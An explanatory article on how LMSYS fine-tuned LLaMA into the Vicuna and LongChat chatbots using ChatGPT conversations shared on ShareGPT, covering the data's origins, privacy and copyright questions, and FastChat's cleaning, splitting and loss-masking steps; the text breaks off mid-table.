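# Fine-tuning language models on shared chatbot conversations: ShareGPT, Vicuna and LongChat

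## Base models, chat assistants and the first Vicuna

Fine-tuning on shared conversations turns a language model that has only learned to continue text into a chat assistant. Developers collect conversations that users have had with an existing chatbot and published themselves, then train the model further on the chatbot's answers. The method became widely known in spring 2023, when a group of university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations from the website ShareGPT. Three months later the same group released LongChat, a variant for longer conversations. Both started from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had released in February 2023.

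### What a base model learns

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of base models whose training text was 82 percent general web pages, with the rest from program code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two smaller models, 7B and 13B, are named for their roughly 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each was trained on one trillion tokens.

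At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

This procedure doesn't explicitly teach facts or reasoning, but learning a good deal of both helps a model predict text. A network that has stored something about Tanzania will better predict the word after "The capital of Tanzania is" than one that has only learned English grammar. LLaMA-13B answered 46.9 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 43.9 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. However, the test suits a base model because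 it doesn't require holding a conversation. Touvron and colleagues placed five solved examples before each question, so that an answer was the obvious continuation, and for multiple-choice tasks they took the option the model rated most probable.

### Why a base model may not answer

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On the open web, a question may be followed by an answer, another question from the same exam paper, or a forum member asking for details.

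In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, because it was predicting the pattern of a random web page. Fortune (2022) described the same failure as the model writing more phrases like the request, which is plausible text for a web page that lists things to explain to a six-year-old.

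How often this happens depends on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each output as an answer or a mere continuation, regardless of quality. Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was wrapped in a short text introducing a conversation between a user and an assistant, which makes an answer the likelier continuation. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without the wrapping. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining text already contained questions joined to their answers. They did not confirm this, and they tested only mathematics, but the term "base model" needs care because some recent ones were probably trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. LLaMA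 is a cleaner case for studying what fine-tuning changes.

### One question, two models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the Vicuna team, compares LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which was fine-tuned from it. In one example, the user asks an MMLU question with four options about what happens if the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, buys bonds in the secondary market, and requests only the answer. Both responses had the economics right, but only Vicuna-13B followed the instruction. LLaMA-13B wrote a full sentence saying that the Federal Reserve does this to increase the money supply, while Vicuna-13B returned only option A, "the money supply will increase".

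The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated its earlier sentence and produced a numbered list. The first item was increasing the money supply, the second was increasing the money supply and lowering the discount rate, and the third repeated the second and added "increasing the money supply" again. Repetition like this comes from the same training objective, because once a passage starts repeating itself, more repetition is often the most likely continuation. Vicuna-13B gave three separate examples, on interest rates, inflation and employment, each with a short explanation.

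GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred Vicuna's reply and called it relevant and accurate. But in its first example, Vicuna wrote that bond purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages, car loans and credit cards, which is backwards. Purchases raise bond prices and so lower yields, and other borrowing rates tend to fall too. *Fed Asset Buying and Private Borrowing Rates* (Bauer, 2012) found that the announcements of the Federal Reserve's first large purchase programme lowered yields on government bonds, mortgage securities and corporate bonds by close to one percentage point, and mortgage rates by less.

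Vicuna's own developers picked this single exchange, so it illustrates the difference between the models but does not measure it. It also shows that an answer can take on the form of a good reply while its content stays wrong, and that a strong model acting as judge can miss the error.

### Fine-tuning and its vocabulary

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a much smaller, chosen data set. The network keeps its structure and starts from its pretrained parameters. Vicuna was produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which the data consist of example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now mostly in texts where a helpful reply follows a request.

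OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning before Vicuna existed. To train InstructGPT, which succeeded GPT-3 in OpenAI's paid service, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. After this step alone, the contractors preferred the model's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The researchers then trained the model further on human rankings of its outputs. After both steps, human evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

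OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offered the explanation that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities that the base model already has but that are hard to bring out by careful prompting. The procedure used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves little room for teaching anything new. Vicuna's later versions used an even smaller proportion of data, about 370 million tokens of conversation, or roughly one for every 2,700 tokens used to pretrain LLaMA-13B. Even so little data may teach a model some knowledge along with the style. Touvron and colleagues found that a brief round of fine-tuning on instructions raised their largest model's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9 percent.

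A turn is one message, by the user or by the assistant, so the Federal Reserve exchange has four. Context length is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, which was 2,048 for the original LLaMA. The teacher model is the chatbot whose answers appear in the training data, usually ChatGPT, and the student model is the one fine-tuned on those answers. Shared-conversation data consists of real exchanges that users published and developers then collected.

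Besides MMLU, two benchmarks come up often. Both use a model judge, which is a strong language model that scores or compares other models' answers. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in categories from writing to mathematics, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the result is how often it chooses the tested model's answer.

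### From LLaMA to LongChat

Meta (2023) announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The licence covered noncommercial research, and Meta granted access case by case. The 13B model could run on a single graphics processor (GPU), so a university group could now work directly on a capable base model.

Such groups still lacked example answers. For *Alpaca*, released on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003 and had it generate similar ones, which gave them 52,000 instructions with answers. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on this set took three hours on eight GPUs. In a blind comparison by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The team was surprised by the result and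 acknowledged that the test was small and narrow. Each training example had only one instruction and one answer, with no follow-up, and Alpaca's replies were short, like those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers came from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and published under the name LMSYS. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a modified Alpaca recipe that replaced the generated instructions with about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. These came from people's actual use of ChatGPT and often ran over several turns. The team raised the training length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048, which kept longer exchanges together. They claimed that Vicuna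 reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but labelled the claim non-scientific.

The Vicuna announcement pointed readers to Koala, a LLaMA-based chatbot that another Berkeley group was building at the same time. That group offered Koala for academic research only and published just the difference between its parameters and LLaMA's. Vicuna first appeared in the same form because Meta's licence did not let others distribute LLaMA. Users had to get the original parameters from Meta and add the difference to them.

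The LMSYS team introduced LongChat in *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* on 29 June 2023. LongChat came in 7B and 13B sizes, reused the conversations collected for Vicuna, and extended LLaMA's context length eightfold to 16,384 tokens. Vicuna went through four main versions in four months, and the team documented them in FastChat, its public code repository.

| Version | Release (2023) | Base model | Sizes | Main changes |
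|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 30 March | LLaMA | 7B, 13B | First release |
| v1.1 | 12 April | LLaMA | 7B, 13B | New marker for the end of an answer; corrected training loss |
| v1.3 | 22 June | LLaMA | 7B, 13B, 33B | Twice as much ShareGPT data; complete parameters published |
| v1.5 | 1 August | Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | New base model; additional variants with a 16K context length |

The name "Vicuna" therefore covers models with different amounts of training data and, from August, a different base model, so a score for "Vicuna-13B" is hard to interpret without the version number.

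### What $300 paid for

LMSYS reported that training cost about $140 for the 7B Vicuna and $300 for the 13B. The 13B model took one day to train on eight Nvidia A100 processors. At ordinary cloud prices, the two runs would have cost about $500 and $1,000. The team saved money by renting spot instances, which are spare machines that a cloud provider offers at a discount but can take back at any moment, and by using software that resumed interrupted runs elsewhere.

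These sums drew attention because pretraining the base models and building earlier assistants had cost much more. Touvron and colleagues reported 82,432 GPU-hours for pretraining LLaMA-7B and 135,168 for LLaMA-13B. At $3 per A100-hour, the price LMSYS assumed when calculating LongChat's cost, those runs would cost roughly $247,000 and $406,000. Eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours, about one seven-hundredth of what LLaMA-13B had needed. LongChat was similarly cheap, at about $300 and $700 for its two sizes. OpenAI had needed a staff of contractors to build its assistant, and even the generated answers used to train Alpaca had cost almost $500, whereas the conversations on ShareGPT already existed and only had to be collected.

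The $300 paid only for the last stage. Meta had paid for the base model. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the whole LLaMA project used 2,048 processors for about five months, which would cost about $22 million at the same hourly price. OpenAI had paid to develop ChatGPT, the teacher model, and its users had supplied the questions. Vicuna showed that anyone who already had a good base model and many answers from a better chatbot could get a usable assistant for the price of a day's computing.

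These models are now mainly of historical and scientific interest, because current assistants are far better at everything Vicuna was tested on in 2023. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* for version 1.5 lists research as the primary use. In mid-2026 the 7B model still had more than 77,000 downloads in a month, though not all of them were necessarily for research. Vicuna appeals to researchers because its training was simple. LMSYS fine-tuned a well-documented base model in one supervised step, on conversations from one source, and made the training code public. It announced at the outset that it had no plan to release the conversations, so outsiders who want to repeat the experiment have to find their own.

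## Where the shared conversations came from and what they contain

ShareGPT was a free browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public web page. Developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released it in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's launch. Their slogan invited people to share their "wildest" conversations with one click. By the following spring, the site held one of the largest public collections of real ChatGPT conversations, though the developers had not planned for it to be used to train other chatbots.

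### A button for sharing chats

Early ChatGPT users shared their conversations as screenshots, and a long exchange needed several. According to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022), a report on the news site Voicebot, the ShareGPT extension for Chrome and a matching shortcut for Safari added a button at the bottom of the screen that produced a link anyone could open. People used the tool more than 4,500 times in the first few days. The ShareGPT website displayed shared conversations, and some soon had thousands of visitors. In the most popular ones, users asked ChatGPT to explain the meaning of life in five paragraphs, to draw an American flag, and to run a Harry Potter text game with multiple-choice options.

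Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of ShareGPT's documentation, including the code that turned a chat into a record. The browser extension read the conversation from the page and used each message box's background colour to tell the user's messages from ChatGPT's. It saved the user's messages as plain text and ChatGPT's as HTML, and sent both to ShareGPT's database with a thumbnail of the user's profile picture. The database returned an identifier, which became the last part of the link. The record did not include which model had answered, so the data mix responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without labels.

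ShareGPT also had a programming interface (API) that let other software add conversations or look them up. A program could list conversations 50 at a time, sort them by date or number of views, and search their titles. Each entry included an identifier that the program could use to fetch the conversation itself. LMSYS collected its conversations through public APIs of this kind.

The developers later switched off the lookup function because of excess traffic, but people kept sharing conversations. ShareGPT held 305,000 samples when Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied users' requests in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, though the researchers could download only a fraction of them. Eccleston published the last version of the extension in June 2023. In early 2024, reviewers on the Chrome Web Store's *ShareGPT* page complained that it no longer created links. According to a notice in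 a later copy of the documentation at Ecosyste.ms, maintenance had ended by 2024 and the API had closed permanently. ChatGPT now has its own share links.

### Unofficial copies

LMSYS kept its conversations private, so researchers who wanted to study or train on them had to use copies made by third parties.

The best-known copy came from anon8231489123, an anonymous account on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The account last updated it in April 2023. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues used this copy, as did *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which compares twelve data sets for fine-tuning. Other people then reposted it, including noznarb, whose version, *ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered*, comes with scripts for cleaning the data and removing duplicates.

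The origin of a second line of copies is even less clear. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, the uploader reports that an anonymous user of the message board 4chan "allegedly" collected the conversations before the interface closed. The card lists the data set's curators as "None".

Published findings about "ShareGPT data" therefore usually concern one of these copies. The copies come from the same website and few months as Vicuna's training set, so they probably resemble it closely, but nobody outside LMSYS can check how much they overlap with it.

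### Why the sizes differ

Sources give at least seven different figures for the size of the data, mostly because some count whole conversations and others count pieces of them.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | LMSYS | Conversations collected for the first Vicuna, March 2023 |
| 125,000 | LMSYS | Conversations used for Vicuna v1.3 and v1.5 |
| 52,000 and 90,000 | Hugging Face | Conversations in the older and newer versions of one unofficial copy |
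| 94,145 | Ouyang, Wang and colleagues | Pieces of about 51,000 conversations from an unofficial copy |
| 168,864 | Wang and colleagues | Pieces of at most 2,048 tokens from an unofficial copy |
| 305,000 | Ouyang, Wang and colleagues | Samples on the ShareGPT site in 2023 |

The conversations were split into pieces because many were too long to process at once. For Vicuna v1.3, LMSYS used 370 million tokens from 125,000 conversations, an average of about 3,000 tokens each, but the base model, LLaMA, could handle only 2,048 at a time. Wang and colleagues followed LMSYS in cutting long conversations into blocks of that length. Their 168,864 examples are fragments of a smaller number of conversations, so that count is not directly comparable with LMSYS's 125,000.

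An eighth figure, 140,000, is a mistake. LMSYS first gave it as the number of conversations used to train version 1.3, exactly twice the original 70,000. Lianmin Zheng of the Vicuna team (lmzheng) later changed it to 125,000 in *Update README.md*, without giving a reason. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues how open AI models are, still lists 140,000.

Filtering also changes the number of conversations. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 ShareGPT dialogues. They removed repeated queries and conversations that a language detector marked as non-English, which left about 50,000.

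### What users asked for

In the copy that Wang and colleagues used, the average piece has 3.2 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. They counted rounds after the conversations were split, so the full conversations must have been longer on average. The average prompt is 71 tokens and the average reply 358, so ChatGPT wrote about five-sixths of the text. By comparison, the generated answers in the Alpaca data average 65 tokens.

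Gudibande and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen user queries from ShareGPT and sorted them by hand:

| Category | Share of queries (percent) |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 31 |
| General questions | 16 |
| Coding | 16 |
| Not in English | 14 |
| Brainstorming | 8 |
| Chat | 6 |
| Summarising | 4 |
| Rewriting | 2 |
| Invalid | 2 |

These shares are rough. Each query in a sample of 50 counts for two percentage points, so a share of 31 percent is impossible. It is probably a slip for 32, which would also bring the total to 100. Sampling error matters more, since eight coding queries out of 50 are compatible with a true share between about 8 and 29 percent. The seven non-English queries are odd, because the researchers had filtered the data set for English. Either they drew the sample before filtering, or the language detector missed a lot of non-English text.

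Ouyang, Wang and colleagues did a much larger analysis, using GPT-4 to label all 94,145 pieces over about ten days. GPT-4 generated its own labels, producing 13,783 task types, which the researchers merged into broader groups. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and found none plainly wrong. Help with writing made up 21.3 percent of the requests and help with coding 19.9 percent. About a quarter of requests concerned technology, and another quarter concerned education, business or language.

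The remaining requests varied widely. Analysis, such as interpreting a Robert Frost poem for a literature class, accounted for 7.3 percent. Evaluation, of CVs for example, made up 4 percent, discussion 3.8 percent, personal advice 3 percent, planning 2.7 percent and design 2.5 percent. One user wanted a route from London to Nice in an electric car, with charging stops and no more than five hours of driving a day. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues compared these requests with 2,911 public data sets from language research. Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of those data sets, and most of their text came from Wikipedia and news. Almost every ShareGPT user, by contrast, wanted freely written text, which gave people building assistants in 2023 a good reason to prefer ShareGPT to the older academic collections.

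Gudibande and colleagues also measured how much the queries in their data repeat one another. They compared each query with the most similar other query using BLEU, which scores the overlap of words and short phrases between two texts. The average score was 8 percent, compared with 61 percent in Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection built from academic language tasks.

The 8 percent figure is for a mixture called ShareGPT-Mix, which combines the 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues with about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a corpus comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The researchers removed duplicate queries before measuring similarity, which lowers the score. BLEU also compares wording, so two requests for a cover letter count as dissimilar if they are phrased differently. These details don't fully explain the gap between 8 and 61 percent.

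Two of the conversations that Gudibande and colleagues reprint illustrate the range. In one, a user works with ChatGPT to estimate the size of the American market for identity-management software. In the other, a user invents an elven capital called Oniver and has ChatGPT ask questions about its history, its economy and the politics of its magic.

### What people choose to share

ShareGPT's conversations are a self-selected sample. Only people who had heard of the extension could use it, and they chose which conversations to publish. They came from ChatGPT's early users, about 80 percent of whom were men at the launch in 2022, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. The programming interface may have added another bias, because it listed the most-viewed conversations first unless a program asked for the newest. Anyone who downloaded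 only part of the list in that order would have favoured popular conversations. It is not known how the anonymous collectors downloaded theirs.

Hugging Face's *sharetrawl* (2026), a current successor, collects conversations by searching web archives, code repositories and forums for public share links. By September 2026 it had gathered 244,484 conversations with nine services, 114,198 of them with ChatGPT. It warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", and that the collection therefore doesn't represent ordinary use.

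This selection may both help and harm training. A user who publishes an answer because it was impressive has given it a crude quality check, and many dull or failed attempts stay private. That probably makes the average shared answer better than a random one from ChatGPT's logs. But an answer can please its reader and still be wrong, and some people share answers because they are absurd. ShareGPT's records don't include the reason for sharing, so developers cannot tell from them whether an answer was admired or ridiculed. The market-size estimate looks more like someone's working notes than a showpiece, and users presumably also shared links to save their work or pass it to a colleague.

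Researchers could measure how far the shared conversations differ from ordinary use once OpenAI gave them access to its own records. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 80 percent of conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the shares as about 29 percent for practical guidance, which includes tutoring and everyday advice, and 24 percent each for the other two. The newsletter Forklightning notes that computer programming made up only 4.2 percent of messages.

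Coding is almost five times as common in the ShareGPT copy as in ordinary use, while the share of writing is similar. Differences in timing and counting may explain more of this gap than sharing habits do. The ShareGPT conversations date from ChatGPT's first months, when programmers made up a larger share of users, and use has changed quickly since. During the period of OpenAI's study, writing fell from 36 to 24 percent and seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent. One study also counted pieces of conversations, while the other counted single messages.

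ChatGPT use has since shifted away from work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025, based on OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 55 to 64 percent of conversations are personal. Writing is the largest work category in all four countries, and much of it consists of CVs, job applications and professional emails. Students there ask mostly about science, technology and mathematics. A model fine-tuned on ShareGPT alone would learn from the conversations of users who no longer resemble ChatGPT's current users.

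A public collection of chatbot conversations can match private use closely in one area and poorly in another, even when both cover much the same years. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares the Australian part of one such collection, WildChat, with OpenAI's global figures. Writing accounts for 38.3 percent of work conversations in WildChat and 39.6 percent in OpenAI's data. Outside work, self-expression accounts for 40.7 percent of conversations in WildChat but only 11.0 percent in OpenAI's data. A single overall comparison would hide this contrast between work and non-work use. WildChat's users did not choose individual chats to publish, as ShareGPT's did, so the two collections may have different biases.

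### Privacy and consent

Everyone whose conversation appeared on ShareGPT had pressed a button to put it there, and the site let visitors browse what others had shared. This is the strongest reply to the charge that collectors invaded users' privacy, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about consent. Someone who sends a friend a link to a funny exchange has agreed to let people read it, but not to have it copied in bulk and used to train a commercial chatbot's rivals. ShareGPT's users did not know they were writing training data, whereas Wang and colleagues note that the human-written data sets in their comparison came largely from people who did.

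Some shared conversations contain personal details. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues observe that a noticeable part of the requests came from people in marginalised groups who were looking for help. In one example, a user describes their father's insults and threats, the family business and their own autism, and asks whether to be concerned. Such a message may identify its writer to relatives or acquaintances even without a name. The uploader of the 90,000-conversation copy expects it to contain "little or no personal information" because ChatGPT warns users not to enter any. That warning is poor evidence of what people type, and the uploader admits to not having checked.

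Users may also be unable to withdraw a conversation once others have copied it. A person could ask ShareGPT to delete a page, but there is nobody to ask when a data set has no named curator, and every re-upload makes removal harder. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* state that their data contain personal information, approve each request for access by hand, and forbid attempts to identify anyone. When a person asks them to remove a conversation, they delete it from the next weekly release and all earlier versions, and anyone using the data must delete it too once notified. These rules depend on the honesty of the people who download the data, but the 2023 copies had no comparable procedure.

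In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of conversations that users had shared through ChatGPT's own link function, some of them about health and relationships. The users had ticked a box that let search engines find the chats, but many had apparently not understood what it meant. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to take the pages out of their results.

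### Copyright and OpenAI's terms

The unofficial copies carry conflicting licences. Wang and colleagues list theirs under Apache 2.0, a common software licence. The page for noznarb's re-upload lists the Unlicense, which gives up the author's rights, and the uploader of the 90,000-conversation copy chose CC0, which does much the same. Only someone who holds rights in a text can license it, and the people who chose these licences did not write the questions or the answers.

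The CC0 uploader argues that no licence is necessary because machine output has no copyright in the United States and some other countries. The US Copyright Office takes the same position on text that a model generates without a human author. But this argument covers only ChatGPT's side of the conversation. Users wrote the prompts, and some, like the inventor of Oniver, put in a good deal of original work. Others pasted in other people's material. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* make the narrower and more defensible claim that their licence covers the compilation and the labels they added, while the conversations remain the work of the people and models that wrote them.

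OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. LMSYS limited the Vicuna demo to non-commercial use, cited OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices, and asked readers to report possible violations. The uploader of the 90,000-conversation copy argued that the terms don't apply, because people who download the data are not using OpenAI's service.

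That argument has some merit, because a contract binds only those who accept it, and a developer who never opened an OpenAI account hasn't agreed to its terms. But few developers were in that position. The Vicuna team, for example, used GPT-4 to grade its model's answers. The uploader doesn't address whether a customer's promise also covers text that other customers generated, which is open to interpretation.

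Gudibande and colleagues note that because people had already posted so many of ChatGPT's answers, a developer could build a large data set for free "without ever having to interact with the company's API". In their conclusion, they ask whether open-source developers should keep making progress by "stealing" (their quotation marks) what OpenAI and others have built, and what legal protection companies might seek.

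The disputes of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about direct collection, in which a developer questions a rival's model on a large scale and trains on the replies. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude. The model's developer can respond to direct collection by looking for suspicious patterns of use, invoking its terms against the account holder and closing the accounts. It can't use these remedies against someone who downloads conversations that other people have already published.

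## How a conversation becomes a training example

A model cannot learn directly from a ShareGPT page because the page contains web markup and button labels and may be longer than the model can handle. LMSYS's code turns the page into sequences of tokens and marks which tokens the model should learn to produce.

An invented conversation illustrates the steps. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python program that renames holiday photos by date, and ChatGPT writes one with two functions. In the second round, the user reports that the program crashes on pictures from an old camera and pastes in the error messages, and ChatGPT corrects the first function. In the third, the user asks for the same correction in the second function and gets it. The user then types "Perfect, thanks!" and shares the page before a reply appears.

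### Cleaning the web page

FastChat's cleaning script starts by trimming the ends of the conversation. It removes a final user message, such as "Perfect, thanks!", because no answer follows for the model to learn from. It also removes an assistant message that opens the record. The remaining messages should form complete rounds, each with a question and an answer.

The script then converts the messages from HTML to Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings. ChatGPT writes in Markdown and its website converts it to HTML for display, so this step roughly restores the original text. Without this step, the student model would learn to put HTML tags in its answers.

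ChatGPT's page showed the name of the programming language and a "Copy code" button above each block of code. After conversion, the first line of the photo program might read "pythonCopy codeimport os". The script finds this pattern, deletes the button's label and puts the language name and the code on separate lines. Before converting, it also removes two kinds of layout tag because they would spoil the underscores and indentation in code, and a Python program with the wrong indentation often doesn't run.

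The script also removes other text left over from the interface. If the user had asked ChatGPT to regenerate its first answer, the saved text might begin with "2 / 2", the counter for switching between versions. The script deletes such counters at the start of a message, along with labels giving the number of characters and words. It also replaces every run of three line breaks with one. Python programmers usually leave two blank lines between functions, which takes three line breaks, so the photo program's functions end up with no blank lines between them. The program still works, but the student is trained on slightly untidier code than ChatGPT wrote.

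Some problems cost a conversation one message, and others remove it from the data altogether:

| What the script finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An assistant message at the start, or a user message at the end | Removes the message |
| Two messages in a row from the same speaker | Discards the conversation |
| "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT" in any message | Discards the conversation |
| An answer that begins with ChatGPT's "Too many requests" notice | Discards the conversation |
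| HTML that it cannot convert | Discards the conversation |
| An empty message | Keeps only the complete rounds before it |
| Fewer than 16 characters in total | Discards the conversation |
| A record of ChatGPT plugins | Discards the conversation |
| The same identifier or the same first round as an earlier conversation | Discards the later conversation |

The list of blocked words is the crudest of these rules. It is presumably meant to stop the student from calling itself ChatGPT, but the script searches the user's messages as well as the answers. If our user had asked for a program that sends the photos to OpenAI for captioning, the script would have discarded all three rounds. LMSYS's code also adds questions about the model's identity, and other developers removed refusals, but these steps change the model's behaviour more than the format of its data.

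The duplicate check compares only the first question and the first answer. Two people who ask the same question usually get differently worded answers, so both conversations stay. If someone shares a chat after one round and again after five, the script keeps whichever copy comes first in the file, which may be the shorter one.

A separate, optional script in FastChat filters conversations by language. It joins all the messages in a conversation and uses a language detector to assign one language to the whole text. It can then keep only the conversations in a chosen language, or remove them. A Spanish lesson conducted half in English is therefore labeled as either Spanish or English.

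LMSYS described its cleaning as removing "some inappropriate or low-quality samples". The public script identifies low-quality samples almost entirely by their format. It doesn't check whether the photo program works or whether an answer is true. The script may differ from what LMSYS ran for the first Vicuna. Its rule about ChatGPT's plugins was probably added later, because the plugins appeared only a week before Vicuna did.

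### Splitting long conversations

The splitting script divides long conversations into segments that fit within LLaMA's 2,048-token limit. It counts the tokens in each message, adds a small allowance for the labels that separate messages, and puts as many whole rounds into each segment as will fit.

Suppose the three rounds about the photo program have 1,300, 900 and 500 tokens. The first two add up to 2,200, which is too many, so the first round becomes its own segment. The second and third together have 1,400 tokens and form another segment.

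The two segments become separate training examples, and the training program may use them thousands of examples apart. In the second segment, the user asks for a correction to "the second function", but the program containing that function is in the first. ChatGPT had the program in its context when it answered, so it used the right variable names. The student is trained to predict the same answer without the program, including names that can't be worked out from the segment. A model can learn from this to make up plausible details when it should ask what the user means. The code gives the segment the same opening as a new conversation, so nothing in it indicates that an earlier part is missing.

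One such example will hardly matter among many thousands, but the problem is not rare, because even a conversation of average length was too long for one segment. Many later messages make sense without the earlier ones, so the missing context matters little for them.

Splitting by whole rounds can still lose text. A round of more than 2,048 tokens stays in one piece, but the training program later cuts off its end, so the model trains on an answer that stops in the middle. An adapted copy of the splitting script also has a bug that drops the last round of a conversation if it doesn't fit with the rounds before it. With rounds of 900, 900 and 500 tokens, our user's third request would be lost. It is not known whether Vicuna lost any rounds this way.

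Longer context has since made most of this splitting unnecessary. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on sequences of 131,072 tokens, 64 times Vicuna's limit. The model's developers join many shorter conversations to fill each sequence. They drop any sample that doesn't fit cleanly, whereas Vicuna's training program would have cut it short.

### The chat template

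A base model takes in a single stream of tokens, with no separate input for each speaker, so a chat template marks who is speaking by placing fixed text around the messages. Vicuna's template, which FastChat documents for each version, opens by describing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". It then puts "USER:" before each user message and "ASSISTANT:" before each answer.

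Vicuna 1.1 and later versions add an end-of-sequence token after every answer. This token is a single vocabulary entry that marks the end of a text and never appears as ordinary writing. The model has to learn to produce it, because otherwise it would continue past the end of its answer, perhaps by generating the user's next question.

Developers need to use the same template when they run the finished model. Their software writes the opening description, the user's label and message, and the assistant's label, then lets the model continue. The model was trained on thousands of examples in this format, so an answer is by far the most likely continuation. When the model produces the end-of-sequence token, the software stops generating text and gives the user another turn.

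The first Vicuna, v0, had no such token after its answers. Three hash signs came before each speaker's label, so the software had to check the text for the hash signs that would open the next user turn. Three hash signs also mark a small heading in Markdown, so a program that stopped at the first three hash signs could cut off an answer at its first heading. LMSYS said that the new marker in v1.1 made it easier to determine when to stop and worked better with other software libraries.

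The notes for v1.1 also list a fix to the computation of the fine-tuning loss "for better model quality", but they don't describe what had been wrong or how much the fix helped. Since LMSYS changed the template and the loss in the same release, comparing v0 with v1.1 can't separate their effects.

### Counting only the assistant's tokens

The student should learn to answer like ChatGPT, but it has no need to learn to write like ChatGPT's users. Loss masking makes this distinction. The model reads the entire segment, but the training program counts its prediction errors only on the assistant's tokens:

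L = −Σ m_j log p(t_j | t_<j)

Here t_j is the token at position j, t_<j is the sequence of tokens before it, and −log p is the same penalty as in pretraining. The mask m_j is 1 on the assistant's tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, and 0 on everything else. Setting m_j to 1 everywhere gives the ordinary pretraining loss.

A ten-token exchange shows the difference. A user asks for the capital of Peru, and the assistant replies that it is Lima. The probabilities are made up, and for simplicity the assistant's label counts as one token.

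| Token | Probability | −log p | Mask | Counted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Peru | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 0 |
| ? | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| It | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
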